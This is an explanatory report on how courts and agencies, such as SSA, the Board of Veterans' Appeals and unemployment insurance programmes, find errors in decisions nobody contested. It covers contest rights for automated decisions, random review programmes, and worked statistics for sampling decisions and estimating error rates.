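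Some people who lose debt collection cases by default presumably owed the money and had nothing to say, but others never had a real chance to respond. Karbeling and Hemmons (2023), in *Six Practical Ways Courts Can Reduce Default Judgments in Debt Collection Cases*, read the reasons defendants gave when they asked the Philadelphia Municipal Court to reopen default judgments. The most common reason was that they had received no notice of the case. Some said they had not understood that they were supposed to appear, several said court staff had sent them to the wrong room, and some said the debt collector had told them they didn't need to come.

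Only about 1 per cent of defendants who lose by default make this request, and the court's notice of judgment does not mention that they can. People who do ask have an incentive to say that no letter came, since that is a good excuse. Greiner, Jimenez and Lupica argue in *Engaging Financially Distressed Consumers* that more often than not the summons did arrive, but fear, shame or hopelessness kept people from acting on it. If so, most defendants could still fail to appear even if the court delivered every summons.

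Greiner and Matthews (2015), in *The Problem of Default, Part I*, tested whether a letter could reduce defaults. In Boston, volunteer lawyers offered free help outside the courtroom, but so few defendants came that the lawyers outnumbered their clients three to one. The researchers interviewed defendants and found that most had stayed away because they felt overwhelmed, misinformed or confused. They then randomly assigned defendants to three groups (The Practice, *Drawn to Action*, 2017).

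A control group received no extra mail. A second group received a letter from the legal aid provider, a tick-box form for answering the lawsuit, envelopes addressed to the court and to the collector's lawyer, a map to the courthouse, and a calendar sticky note with a reminder to go to court. The third group received the same packet with the envelopes already stamped, and a postcard the day before of a cartoon figure promising that help was on the way.

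Defendants who received either packet were roughly twice as likely as the control group to answer the lawsuit, and roughly twice as likely to attend the first hearing. Because the packets were assigned at random, they must have caused the difference. So at least some of the silence in the control group was not a considered choice by people who knew they had no defence.

The stamps and the postcard made no detectable difference. Both mailed groups received the letter, form, map and sticky note, so the trial could not show which of these mattered. By 2017 the researchers had begun a larger trial in more courts to compare cartoon letters, text-only letters and letters in several languages.

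Even if a packet doubles the response rate, most defendants will still not respond unless at least a quarter would have done so without it. If 10 per cent would have responded anyway, which is about the California figure, doubling the rate leaves 80 per cent who do not.

The trial also measured participation rather than errors in the claims. According to The Practice, collectors often don't gather evidence when they expect no opposition, so a defendant who appears and asks for proof has a good chance of winning. She might win even if she owes the debt. With more participation, fewer people would lose without proof, but nobody would know how many of the original claims were false.

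An agency could adapt the design to learn about its own decisions. Suppose it refuses 20,000 people and sends its usual letter to a randomly chosen half and a clearer letter to the rest. The usual letter leads to 500 appeals, of which 300 succeed. The clearer letter leads to 1,000 appeals, of which 500 succeed. The clearer letter has therefore produced 500 extra appeals and 200 extra successes, a success rate of 40 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the appeals that would have come in anyway. This assumes that the clearer letter did not help people who would have appealed anyway to argue their cases.

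If the appeal decisions are right, the agency now knows that at least 5 per cent of its refusals were wrong. With the usual letter, it would have found only 3 per cent. It has also learned that some people with good cases were not appealing. But 9,000 people did not appeal even after the clearer letter. They may differ from those who did, so the agency can't assume that the 40 per cent figure applies to them.

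Few notice reforms have been tested this way. Connecticut made health insurers put a plain-language notice about free help on the front page of every denial, and Pollitz and colleagues report that more people then reached the state's assistance office. There was no comparison group, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from the notice. Texas Appleseed (2024), an advocacy group, user-tested a letter packet for people sued over debts and recommended a pilot to measure its effect in court.

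### The case for a right to contest

Europe's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right to contest some automated decisions. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make them only if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person express their point of view, get a human to intervene and contest the decision.

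The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make such decisions more freely, but they must tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The duty to tell people matters for the naming step.

Both laws apply only when no human takes a meaningful part in the decision. Where a caseworker finalises the software's recommendations, as in Colorado, an agency could argue that neither law applies, although a caseworker who approves every recommendation adds little to the decision.

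The best argument for a right to contest is that an auditor who rechecks a decision against the recorded facts will approve it even if those facts are wrong, while the affected person may know that they are wrong. For example, a woman who spent two weeks at her sister's before living on the street knows that she is homeless, whatever a caseworker recorded, and a right to contest gives her a way to correct the record.

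People may also deserve a hearing even if it rarely changes the result. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) argues for contestation mainly on these grounds of procedural fairness, and adds that organisations benefit because challenges reveal defects they would otherwise miss. A challenge can sometimes correct far more than one decision. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) cites the British students who forced the withdrawal of an algorithm that had set their A-level (school-leaving) grades.

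Stewart argues that most existing rules require only an explanation. A loan applicant refused for "insufficient credit history" knows the reason, but she can't check whether the lender read her history correctly or treated similar applicants the same way. Even if she could, she would need somewhere to appeal, a reviewer who applies clear standards, and a remedy if she wins. Stewart proposes letting people submit altered versions of their own case to see whether the result changes, without seeing the code. In the double-counted wages example, the woman could enter her wages once and see her payment rise by $60.

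Stewart supports this with 168 legal challenges to algorithmic decisions, brought between 2012 and 2025. Of the cases that had ended, challengers won or obtained a substantial settlement in 101 of the 109 where they had some access to evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 where they had none. Stewart acknowledges that selection almost certainly explains much of this gap, and his coding rules may add to it. In borderline cases, he counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which people with strong cases are more likely to be able to do. He also coded every case himself, though he rechecked a sample. The results fit his argument, but they only weakly support the claim that access to evidence would help people who currently don't contest decisions.

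### Contest rights as a way to find errors

A right to contest, like any system that relies on complaints, misses wrongful grants. It also misses decisions that people never hear about, unless a separate duty to inform them works in practice. Even if that duty works, most of these reforms act on the claiming step, which in the invented example above could uncover at most 28 per cent of the errors.

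Which errors people report also depends on how organisations respond. Pi, Lichner and their co-authors studied 43 well-documented cases in which people challenged AI systems. The organisations often denied responsibility, played down the harm, restricted how people could complain, or delayed. Challengers tended to do better when the harm was tangible and they could trace it to the system, and when they had allies and public attention. People who each lose $60 a month to an error and do not know one another have few of these advantages. Because the researchers chose prominent cases, the average complaint probably fares worse than those they studied.

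Felstiner and colleagues also worried that reforms such as free legal help and simpler courts could mostly help people who were already better placed. These reforms help people who have already named an injury and blamed someone for it, and education, money and connections may affect who gets that far.

Gupta's figures suggest that poorer people often lack basic information, so a clear notice that supplies it might instead help them more than it helps people who already had it. The doubling in Boston does not settle this, because an average does not show who responded.

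But even if a letter helps everyone in the same proportion, the gap can grow. Suppose software wrongly refuses 100 people in a rich district and 100 in a poor one, and that without the letter, 20 people in the first and 5 in the second would appeal and win. A letter that doubles both numbers raises them to 40 and 10, so the gap grows from 15 people to 30. An auditor who relied on successful appeals would still see four errors in the rich district for every one in the poor district, although the software made 100 in each.

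## How human adjudication reviews decisions nobody appealed

Judges and officials also leave most uncontested decisions unchecked. Courts in particular rely on the parties to point out mistakes, so a case gets little scrutiny when one party stays silent.

### Default judgments and guilty pleas

When a defendant in a US federal court does not answer a debt lawsuit for a fixed sum, Rule 55 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure directs the court clerk to enter judgment once the creditor swears to the amount, and no judge has to read the file. Most debt cases are in state courts, where the rules vary. *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2020) reports that more than 70 per cent of debt lawsuits end in default judgments.

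The creditor's sworn statement is only as reliable as the creditor's records. Many plaintiffs are debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts in bulk and often receive little paperwork. The Federal Trade Commission (2013), in *The Structure and Practices of the Debt Buying Industry*, found that consumers disputed about 3 per cent of the debts that buyers tried to collect themselves. Buyers verified only about half of the disputed debts, and nobody had asked them to verify the undisputed 97 per cent. The unverified disputed debts may include genuine ones that a buyer could not document or did not think worth pursuing.

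Courts seldom publish how often they reject unopposed claims. After judgment, a court usually reviews a case again only if the debtor asks, and hardly any of the Philadelphia defendants did.

Guilty pleas formally get more review. According to the US Supreme Court in *Missouri v. Frye* (2012), pleas account for 97 per cent of federal convictions and 94 per cent of state convictions. A federal judge must review every plea to establish that it is voluntary and has a factual basis, but that basis may consist only of the prosecutor's summary and the defendant's agreement with it.

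The hearing can also be very short. In *Three-Minute Justice*, Smith and Maddan (2011) reported that observers in Florida timed arraignments (hearings at which defendants first answer the charge) for minor offences at an average of just under three minutes. About 70 per cent of defendants pleaded guilty or no contest at the arraignment.

In *Innocents Who Plead Guilty*, the National Registry of Exonerations (2015) reported that 261 of 1,702 known exonerees, or 15 per cent, had pleaded guilty. Pleas produce about 95 per cent of convictions, so they account for a much smaller share of known mistakes than of convictions. Probably, people who plead guilty are less often innocent and their innocence is less often discovered, but a list of exonerations can't show how much each contributes to the gap.

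### The European duty to check unfair terms

Many European countries have a fast procedure for unpaid debts called an order for payment. The creditor applies, the court issues an order, and the creditor can enforce it unless the debtor objects in time. In Germany, courts can process these applications by computer, so an automated decision can become binding because the debtor did not object. The order must tell the debtor that the court has not examined whether the creditor is entitled to the money.

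EU law requires more scrutiny of consumer contracts. Under a 1993 directive, an unfair term in a standard contract does not bind the consumer. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Océano Grupo* (2000) that national judges may look for such terms unprompted, and in *Pannon GSM* (2009) that they must do so once they have the necessary facts and law.

*Banco Español de Crédito v Calderón Camino* (2012) applied this to a debtor who had not objected. The bank had lent a man €30,000 to buy a car, with interest of 29 per cent a year on late payments. He fell behind, and the bank applied for an order for about €29,400. Spanish law did not let the judge examine the interest clause unless the debtor objected. The judge struck it out anyway and set the rate at 19 per cent, and the bank appealed.

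The Court of Justice ruled that national law must allow the judge to examine such a clause even if the consumer has not objected. It saw a significant risk that consumers would not object because the time limit was short, a defence cost money, they did not know their rights, or the creditor's application contained too little information.

It also ruled that a judge may not replace an unfair clause with a milder one. A lender who knew that a judge would merely reduce the rate would lose nothing by starting high, especially since most debtors would never raise the matter. On €29,400, interest comes to about €8,500 a year at 29 per cent and about €5,600 at 19 per cent.

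Later cases dealt with national procedures that still prevented the check. In *Finanmadrid* (2016), a Spanish court official could issue a final order without any judge seeing the contract, and the judge who enforced the order could not examine the terms either. In *Profi Credit Polska* (2018), a Polish lender needed to show only a promissory note, so the judge had no contract to read. The Court found both arrangements incompatible with the directive. In *Bondora* (2019), it confirmed that a judge may ask the creditor for the contract. In *SPV Project 1503* (2022), it held that Italian judges must be able to check the terms at the enforcement stage even after an unopposed order has become final. Italy's highest civil court responded in 2023 by requiring judges who issue such orders to check the contract, give reasons and warn the consumer about the consequences of not objecting.

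These rulings establish what judges must do, but there seems to be no EU-wide figure for how often they do it. A 2017 study for the European Commission, led by the Max Planck Institute in Luxembourg, found that practice differed widely between countries. The court cases show that some national procedures still blocked the check years after 2012. They reveal less about judges who could check but had many applications and little time.

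Even a conscientious judge will miss some errors. Reading the contract can expose an unfair interest rate, but it won't show that the debtor has already paid or that the creditor has the wrong person.

### Social Security's sample of unappealed decisions

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) reviews a random sample of its own decisions. When someone claims disability benefits, a state agency decides first. A claimant who is refused can ask that agency to reconsider, and can then have an administrative law judge hear the case afresh. If the judge also refuses, the claimant can appeal to SSA's Appeals Council, but wrongful grants do not reach the Council this way because claimants do not appeal them.

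The Council can also take up a case on its own motion, without being asked. The governing regulation, SSA's *Appeals Council initiates review*, gives it 60 days from the judge's decision to do so. After that, it can change the decision only under the separate rules on reopening. If the Council reviews a decision that granted benefits and the case is still undecided 110 days after the judge's decision, SSA starts paying interim benefits, which the claimant normally keeps even if she loses.

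According to *Own Motion Review*, a section of SSA's staff manual, the Council can sample both favourable and unfavourable decisions that nobody appealed. It selects some at random and others because they have features that make an error more likely. It generally excludes urgent cases, such as terminal illness, and files that are not fully electronic. It looks for the same faults as in an ordinary appeal, such as an error of law or a finding without substantial evidence, and usually ignores mistakes that would not change the result.

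The random sample is small. SSA OIG's *Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable Hearing Decisions* (2017), a report by the agency's inspector general, counted 26,177 such reviews in fiscal years 2011 to 2015. The Council's staff reviewed 1.4 per cent of the 1,819,645 favourable decisions that judges and senior attorneys issued in that time, and the yearly share ranged from 0.8 to 1.7 per cent. By comparison, claimants asked the Council to review more than 125,000 decisions every year from 2014 to 2020, according to SSA OIG.

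A sample of this size can still measure quality, because an estimate's precision depends mainly on how many cases are sampled and very little on what share of all cases they make up. SSA sampled at least 350 cases from each region. But reviewing the sample can correct few individual errors, since 69 of every 70 wrongful grants would be left out of it.

These figures cover only grants, as does the yearly series in SSA's *AC Own Motion Percentage of Randomly Sampled Cases* (2020). The Council can also sample unappealed denials, but the published figures do not show what share of them it reviews.

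Staff approved about four in five of the sampled grants for payment, but the remaining fifth were not all wrongful. SSA OIG followed 809 cases from 2011 that were sent for further review and found that 190 ended in a denial or dismissal, about 5 per cent of all the grants sampled that year. In the other 619, the reviewers had doubts but the claim still succeeded, at least in part.

Those claimants waited longer for a final decision because of the audit. When the Council sent a case back to a judge, the decision took an average of 342 days for cases sampled in 2011 and 483 days for those sampled in 2014. The inspector general estimated that the 2011 reviews saved four to five dollars for every dollar they cost. That estimate counts savings from stopped benefits, so it leaves out the value of finding a wrongful denial. The inspector general also suggested concentrating on grants that were more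 likely to end in denial, and SSA agreed.

### The Bellmon review

SSA had already tried concentrating its reviews, and its own judges sued it. In 1980 Congress told the agency to resume own-motion review, which it had not applied to grants for several years. Members were concerned that judges overturned state agencies' refusals so often, and that some did so far more often than others. The programme was named after Senator Henry Bellmon, who sponsored the requirement.

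According to the federal court's opinion in *Ass'n of Admin. Law Judges, Inc. v. Heckler* (Green, 1984), SSA began in October 1981 by selecting 106 judges, about 13 per cent of the total, who had granted at least 70 per cent of their claims. It planned to review every grant these judges made. Cases from individually selected judges were to make up 63 per cent of all the cases reviewed, and a national random sample 21 per cent.

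The official in charge, Louis Hays, had a reasonable argument for this. Claimants already appealed many denials, but nobody appealed grants. A study had also found that the Council would have changed a larger share of grants by judges with high allowance rates than of grants by other judges. Reviewers with limited time will find more wrongful grants by looking where they are common.

The judges objected that the programme pressed them to deny claims. A selected judge who granted a doubtful claim could expect a review, but if she denied it and the claimant did not appeal, nobody would review the denial. One judge testified that he felt compelled to practise "defensive adjudication". In a 1982 memorandum, Hays warned of "other steps" against judges who did not improve, and the judges understood this as a threat to their jobs.

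The measure of accuracy had the same bias. Suppose a judge grants 80 claims, of which 16 should have failed. Reviewers who look only at grants find an error rate of 20 per cent. If she were more cautious and denied the 30 most doubtful of them, 14 rightly and 16 wrongly, she would make 50 grants with 2 errors, a rate of 4 per cent. The reviewers would see a great improvement, but her errors across the 80 claims would have risen from 16 to 18.

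SSA changed the programme several times. From April 1982 it selected judges by how often the Council corrected their grants instead of by how many claims they granted. In mid-1983 it added some unappealed denials, which an internal working group had recommended three years earlier. In June 1984 it stopped selecting individual judges and moved to national random samples of grants and denials. By then the gap between the selected judges and the random sample had narrowed. SSA took this as a sign of better decisions, but the kind of caution described in the example would also have narrowed the gap.

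Green found that the evidence strongly suggested an "ulterior goal" of reducing allowance rates. Hays's performance plan had listed lower rates as an objective, although he said he expected them only as a by-product of better decisions. Green also accepted that SSA had genuine concerns about quality at one Arkansas office, where a judge had reportedly said he did not read the regulations. She concluded that the focus on allowance rates had violated at least the spirit of the law that protects judges' independence, but ordered no changes because SSA had already dropped the targeting.

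Random selection removed the pressure on individual judges but did not guarantee that SSA would learn from the results. GAO's *Social Security* (1989), a report by the auditing office of the US Congress, found that SSA staff reviewed 6,000 grants in 1985 and forwarded 91 per cent for payment, but that the agency did not analyse the results or use them to advise judges. The reviewers also made mistakes. When claimants challenged the Council's reversals, courts upheld only 12 of 136.

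The current regulation forbids SSA from selecting cases for own-motion review based on which judge or office decided them. A computer program does not react to being reviewed, so an auditor can concentrate on its grants without making it more likely to deny claims. But the people who set its thresholds can still respond as the judges did. If their managers count only wrongful grants, they can improve their figures by making the program refuse more people.

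### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

Random selection creates two comparable groups, so it can also show whether review improves decisions. The best evidence comes from the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides veterans' appeals about their benefits. A veteran who loses there can go to a separate court, the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims. In 1999 and 2000, veterans took an estimated 10 per cent of the Board's decisions to the court, according to GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002).

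The Board of Veterans' Appeals began a quality review programme in 1998 to measure accuracy, which required only a computer-drawn sample, and to reduce the number of cases that the court sent back. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) studies how the programme worked from 2003 to 2016. The Board randomly selected between 5 and 10 per cent of its judges' draft decisions, and a team of experienced attorneys read them before the veterans received them. If the attorneys found a legal error, they sent the judge a memorandum so the judge could correct it.

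The researchers, who included David Ames, a former head of the Board's quality review office, obtained data on nearly 600,000 cases and compared reviewed decisions with unreviewed ones. If review removed errors, veterans should have appealed fewer of the reviewed decisions, or the court should have sent fewer of them back to be decided again.

Review had no appreciable effect on appeals or remands. There were enough cases to make the estimates precise, so a sizeable effect is unlikely to have been missed.

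Meanwhile the Board told Congress that 91 to 95 per cent of its decisions were accurate. SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, a summary from the Stanford institute where Ho works, reports that the court remanded nearly three-quarters of the appealed decisions that the reviewers had passed as free of error.

A high remand rate does not by itself disprove a high accuracy rate. If veterans appealed only 10 per cent of decisions and the court found fault with three-quarters of those, the known errors would amount to 7.5 per cent of all decisions, close to what the Board reported. Decisions that both the reviewers and the court examined provide more damaging evidence. Ho and his colleague David Marcus write in SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* that the reviewers found defective reasoning in these decisions at one-sixth of the court's rate.

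This leniency probably explains the missing effect as well. If reviewers pass 94 drafts in 100, their memoranda can improve at most the other six. Ho and colleagues concluded from internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design. The Board wanted to report a high accuracy rate, and every error its reviewers recorded lowered that rate. Ames called the resulting rate "an essentially arbitrary number".

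GAO, an outside auditor, had pushed in the other direction in 2002, when it criticised the Board for understating its accuracy by counting faults in a decision's format. Leaving those out would have raised the 2001 accuracy rate from 87 to 92 per cent. Separating trivial faults from serious ones makes sense, but an agency that can move its accuracy rate by five points by changing a definition should publish the definition with the rate.

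The court's remands are also an imperfect benchmark, because a remand does not establish that the veteran deserved the benefit. Curda (2023) reports in *VA Disability Benefits*, testimony on a later GAO review, that about three-quarters of the reasons for remand concerned inadequate explanations. In many cases the two sides agreed to the remand in mediation, without a judge examining the file. Board officials argued that the requirement to explain a decision is so loosely defined that the court can send back almost anything, but the Board had not studied the causes of remands closely enough to show how far this was true.

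By then the Board was sampling about 300 drafts a month. Its reviewers could record an error only if it was "undebatable" and most of the team agreed. In the Board's newer appeals system, they found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts in 2022, an accuracy rate of 91.9 per cent. Over the four years to 2022, the court fully or partly remanded more than 80 per cent of the cases that veterans appealed. Curda also found that judges could disregard the reviewers' memoranda, and that the Board did not check whether judges had corrected the errors before the decisions went out. The Board had lost the original data behind its accuracy rate for two of the four years.

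### What the Administrative Conference recommended

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, took up these problems in 2021. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021), a report ACUS commissioned, argues that agencies should not judge their decisions by appeals alone. It notes that appealing has a cost, that people have no reason to appeal a grant, and that circumstances unrelated to the quality of a decision, such as whether the government detains an immigrant, affect whether someone appeals.

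The report also mentions that, in the veterans study, the share of decisions with errors was statistically indistinguishable between all cases and the cases that nobody appealed. This is good evidence that unappealed decisions contain errors, but weaker evidence that they contain as many as appealed ones. If veterans appeal 10 per cent of decisions, and 20 per cent of those have errors but only 5 per cent of the rest do, the rate for all decisions is 6.5 per cent, which is close to 5 per cent because most decisions are unappealed. A direct comparison of appealed with unappealed decisions would be more informative.

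ACUS's *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021), the recommendation that followed, lists several ways to choose cases for review. An agency with few cases can review them all. A larger one can draw a simple random sample, though its reviewers will spend much of their time on sound decisions. It can also oversample the types of cases that often go wrong, or select cases with a known problem, but it may then miss problems that nobody suspects. ACUS suggests using more than one method. A random sample can reveal an unexpected problem, and a targeted review can then show how widespread it is.

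The reviewers need enough independence to report bad news. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to arrange, because people inside the deciding office know the work best but may have to criticise colleagues or superiors. They recommend that agencies compare their reviewers' judgments with each other and with an outside measure. An agency should publish the exact criteria behind its accuracy rate, and it should reconsider its standard if courts send back decisions that reviewers approved as often as decisions nobody reviewed. Both recommendations would have applied to the Board of Veterans' Appeals.

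ACUS adds that agencies should not use the results in ways that could improperly influence decisions or personnel matters, which is the lesson of the Bellmon review. They should still give judges and support staff individual feedback, including when a decision was sound, and tell the people who write the rules about recurring mistakes. SSA had learned by the early 2000s that individual remands were not enough, since judges kept making much the same errors. When it later analysed the errors together, it found that some came from ambiguous policies, which it could clarify for everyone.

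The recommendation gives less help to the person whose file contains the error. ACUS asks agencies only to consider passing errors to officials who can remedy them, and does not see quality review as mainly a way to correct individual decisions. An agency could follow this advice and learn from a wrongful denial without paying the claimant the money she is owed.

### Laboratory tests in Harris County

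In Harris County, Texas, which includes most of Houston, routine laboratory testing exposed wrongful convictions that neither the defendants nor the courts had questioned. Police there used cheap chemical kits to test suspected drugs at the roadside. The chemicals change colour when they touch certain drugs, but also when they touch some legal substances. Defendants who could not afford bail often pleaded guilty within days in return for a short sentence. The crime laboratory tested the material anyway, sometimes long after the plea.

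ProPublica's *How a $2 Roadside Drug Test Sends Innocent People to Jail* (Gabrielson and Sanders, 2016) describes one such case. In 2010, Houston police found a white crumb on the floor of Amy Albritton's car, and a roadside test kit indicated cocaine. She pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 45 days in jail. Early the next year, the laboratory found no illegal drug in the crumb.

In *Race and Wrongful Convictions in the United States*, Gross, Possley and Stephens (2017) counted 133 people in Harris County whom courts had cleared of drug crimes after they had pleaded guilty. Some may have believed they were carrying drugs, and others presumably knew they weren't but wanted to go home. The laboratory could find the error in either case because its test of the substance did not depend on what the defendant knew or chose to say.

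We cannot calculate an error rate from the 133 cases without knowing how many guilty pleas the laboratory checked. We also cannot conclude that Harris County's police made more mistakes than police elsewhere. Many other laboratories stop work on a case once the defendant pleads guilty, so the same errors there would leave no record.

Someone had to act on the laboratory's results before they could free anyone. No one had acted on some of the reports for years when prosecutors began a systematic review in 2014, after a newspaper reporter asked about the delays. In 2015 the district attorney changed the office's policy so that prosecutors would generally wait for the laboratory result before accepting a plea.

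## How to sample decisions and estimate their error rate

Auditors who choose the cases themselves know how many they checked, so they can calculate an error rate, which the count of exonerations in Harris County can't provide. The example here is an invented benefits agency whose software makes 200,000 decisions a year. People contest 10,000 of them. The other 190,000 are 150,000 grants, 30,000 denials and 10,000 closures, meaning applications that the claimant withdrew or that the software closed because papers were missing.

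### Defining an error and listing the decisions

Auditors should define what counts as an error before they open a file, or they may adjust the definition as the results come in. Even a definition based on the applicable rules and the true facts leaves open whether a $2 underpayment counts, and how to treat a refusal that the agency made for a bad reason when a good one was available.

US unemployment insurance shows how such choices affect the result. Under the federal Benefit Accuracy Measurement (BAM) programme, each state checks random samples of its own payments and denials. According to *Attachment B-5*, a statistical statement from the US Department of Labor, investigators who check a payment examine everything that affects the claimant's eligibility for that week. When they check a denial, they examine only the issue on which the state based it. Suppose a state denied a man benefits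 because it judged him unavailable for work. If he was available, the denial counts as wrong even if he had earned too little to qualify. This method tests the state's reasoning but overstates how many people should have been paid.

BAM's overpayment rate also excludes payments that count as proper only because state law treats the earlier decision as final. An auditor of uncontested decisions would want to include these payments, since decisions often become final because nobody contested them.

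Next, the auditors need a sampling frame, the list of decisions from which they will draw. They cannot find an error in a decision missing from it. The list should include withdrawals and closures as well as grants and denials, since a claimant may withdraw a valid claim after a clerk wrongly tells her that she has too much in savings. BAM, however, drops denied claims that the claimant withdrew. In the year to June 2023, states discarded 347 of 8,034 sampled earnings-based denials, either because the claimant had withdrawn the claim or because the case did not fit the programme's definition.

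The auditors can check the list against a count from another system, such as the number of applications received. If 204,000 people applied and the list has 200,000 decisions, somebody has to explain the other 4,000. This check would still have missed the relatives in Florida who could not apply because the website had no option for them.

A list can also have gaps in time. The Department of Labor footnotes a state's denial figures if the state drew no sample in some weeks. Such a gap would be serious if the agency had installed new software in one of those weeks.

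The auditors can't tell which decisions are uncontested until the appeal deadline passes, so they have to either wait until then or sample from all 200,000 decisions and sort the cases later. Sampling from all decisions also lets them compare contested with uncontested ones.

### Drawing and reviewing the cases

The auditors decide to review 400 of the 190,000 uncontested decisions. A computer can shuffle the list and take the first 400. Alternatively, since 190,000 divided by 400 is 475, they can pick a random starting point among the first 475 cases and take every 475th case after it. This method, called systematic sampling, works well unless the list has a repeating pattern that lines up with the interval. *Benefits Timeliness and Quality (BTQ) Review System* (2019), which describes a separate federal check on the quality of unemployment decisions, allows either method. In BAM, the Department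 of Labor supplies the random starting numbers, which makes it harder for a state to try several and keep the sample it likes best.

Replacing a lost file with one that is easier to find could understate the error rate, because badly kept files may also contain more mistakes. States may not substitute cases in BTQ reviews of appeal hearings. In 2018 South Carolina had missing or unusable records for 23 of the 83 appeals in its sample. If the invented agency loses 20 of the 400 files in its sample and reviewers find 20 errors in the other 380, the sample's error rate is between 5 per cent, if every lost decision was right, and 10 per cent, if every one was wrong.

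Reviewers should decide each case without knowing what the software decided. Otherwise they may defer to it, as caseworkers did in Colorado, California and Texas. They should see the application, the evidence and the rules, but not the decision letter, the software's score or any later correspondence. Someone else can compare their answers with the original decisions. The sample should include both grants and denials, because reviewers who receive only denials know the outcome of every case.

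Blind review is slower than checking a finished decision, and some files will reveal the outcome. An agency that can't use it for every case could use it for a random half. If the reviewers who saw the original outcomes find far fewer errors than those who did not, they are probably deferring to the software.

A blind reviewer can still repeat a factual mistake in the file, so BAM investigators contact claimants, employers and others who know the facts. In 1991 the Department of Labor compared telephone interviews with in-person interviews in four states. Telephone interviews cost about half as much. They found almost the same rate of overpayment in one state, but only 60 per cent of the in-person rate in the other three. An agency whose reviewers only read files should probably treat its estimate as a minimum for errors that depend on outside facts.

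Some claimants do not reply to investigators. In 2022–23, BAM investigators completed between 43 and 57 per cent of denied cases, depending on the type of denial, without interviewing the claimant. Among paid claims, they found errors in 14 per cent of cases where the claimant answered the questionnaire and 25 per cent where the claimant did not. The Department maintains that missing replies do not significantly affect its national figures, because investigators can use other sources. Claimants must also provide information to stay eligible, so the failure to reply may itself have caused some of the errors. Even so, an audit that dropped everyone who did not reply would have reported too low an error rate.

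### What 20 errors in 400 cases can tell the agency

Suppose the reviewers find 20 errors in the 400 cases. The error rate in the sample is 5 per cent, so the best estimate for all 190,000 uncontested decisions is 9,500 errors. With a different draw, the reviewers might have found 14 errors or 27. A 95 per cent confidence interval allows for this luck, and the simplest formula for it is

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

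where p is the error rate in the sample and n is the number of cases. This gives 5 per cent plus or minus 2.1 points, or 2.9 to 7.1 per cent. A formula devised by the statistician Edwin Wilson, which is more reliable when errors are rare, gives 3.3 to 7.6 per cent. The agency could fairly report a rate of roughly 3 to 8 per cent, which is between 5,700 and 15,200 wrong decisions. If the auditors repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 per cent of their intervals would contain the true rate.

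BAM's results for 2022–23 show how imprecise an estimate from a small sample can be. It estimated that the District of Columbia had overpaid 21.7 per cent of its benefit dollars and Delaware 22.1 per cent. The District's estimate was based on 490 checked payments and had a margin of 3.8 points either way. Delaware had checked only 37, so its margin was 16.6 points and its true rate could have been 6 per cent or 38 per cent.

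Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases, so the hypothetical agency would need to review 1,600 decisions to get within about 1.1 points. A larger sample would not correct for lost files, a flawed list or lenient reviewers, because the interval accounts only for random sampling error.

### What the agency can miss

Suppose the auditors review 300 cases and find no errors. The simple formula gives an interval of zero to zero, which is absurd. A better approach is to ask how high the true error rate could be before 300 correct decisions in a row would be surprising. If the rate is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent.

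For other sample sizes, the upper limit is about 3/n, so statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported no complications in more than 30 operations. If the agency's error rate were 1 per cent, it would have made 1,900 wrong decisions even though the audit found none.

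A faulty rule in the code can be harder still to find. Suppose that one such rule affects 0.2 per cent of the uncontested decisions, or 380 people. The chance that a random sample of 300 includes none of them is

0.998^300 ≈ 0.55

so the auditors would more likely than not miss the rule altogether. They would need to review about 1,500 cases to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

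Stratified sampling can improve the odds. The auditors divide the decisions into groups, called strata, and draw a separate random sample from each. This lets them look harder at the groups where they expect more errors or where errors do more harm. The agency might review 400 cases like this:

| Type of decision | Uncontested decisions | Cases reviewed | Errors found | Weight of each case | Estimated errors |
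|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | 150,000 | 200 | 6 (3%) | 750 | 4,500 |
| Denials | 30,000 | 100 | 10 (10%) | 300 | 3,000 |
| Closures | 10,000 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 100 | 2,000 |
| All | 190,000 | 400 | 36 | | 9,500 (5%) |

A reviewed case's weight is the number of decisions it represents. The reviewers looked at 200 of 150,000 grants, so each grant in the sample has a weight of 750. Without weights, the error rate would appear to be 9 per cent (36 errors in 400 cases), because closures are heavily overrepresented in the sample. Adding up the weights of the cases with errors gives an estimate of 9,500 errors, or 5 per cent of all decisions.

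In this example, the margin for the overall rate is 2.1 points, the same as for a simple sample of 400. But the auditors also get a usable estimate for closures, with a margin of 8 points. A simple sample would have contained about 21 closures, and the margin would have been 17 points.

If the faulty rule affects only denials, its 380 victims make up nearly 1.3 per cent of all denials. The chance of missing them all in 300 randomly chosen denials is about 2 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for 300 cases drawn from all decisions. But the auditors have to guess which decisions the rule affects. If it produces wrongful grants, reviewing denials will never reveal it.

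BAM samples payments and three types of denial separately. States must review at least 150 denials of each type a year, spread over weekly samples. They also record how many payments and denials each sample came from so that they can weight the results, as the Department of Labor's *UI Benefit Accuracy Measurement Fact Sheet* explains. In 2022–23, states reviewed about 7,700 of the 1.4 million denials over how a job had ended, and about 7,700 of the 3.3 million over continuing eligibility, such as whether the claimant was looking for work. Each reviewed case therefore represented about 182 denials in the first group and 427 in the second.

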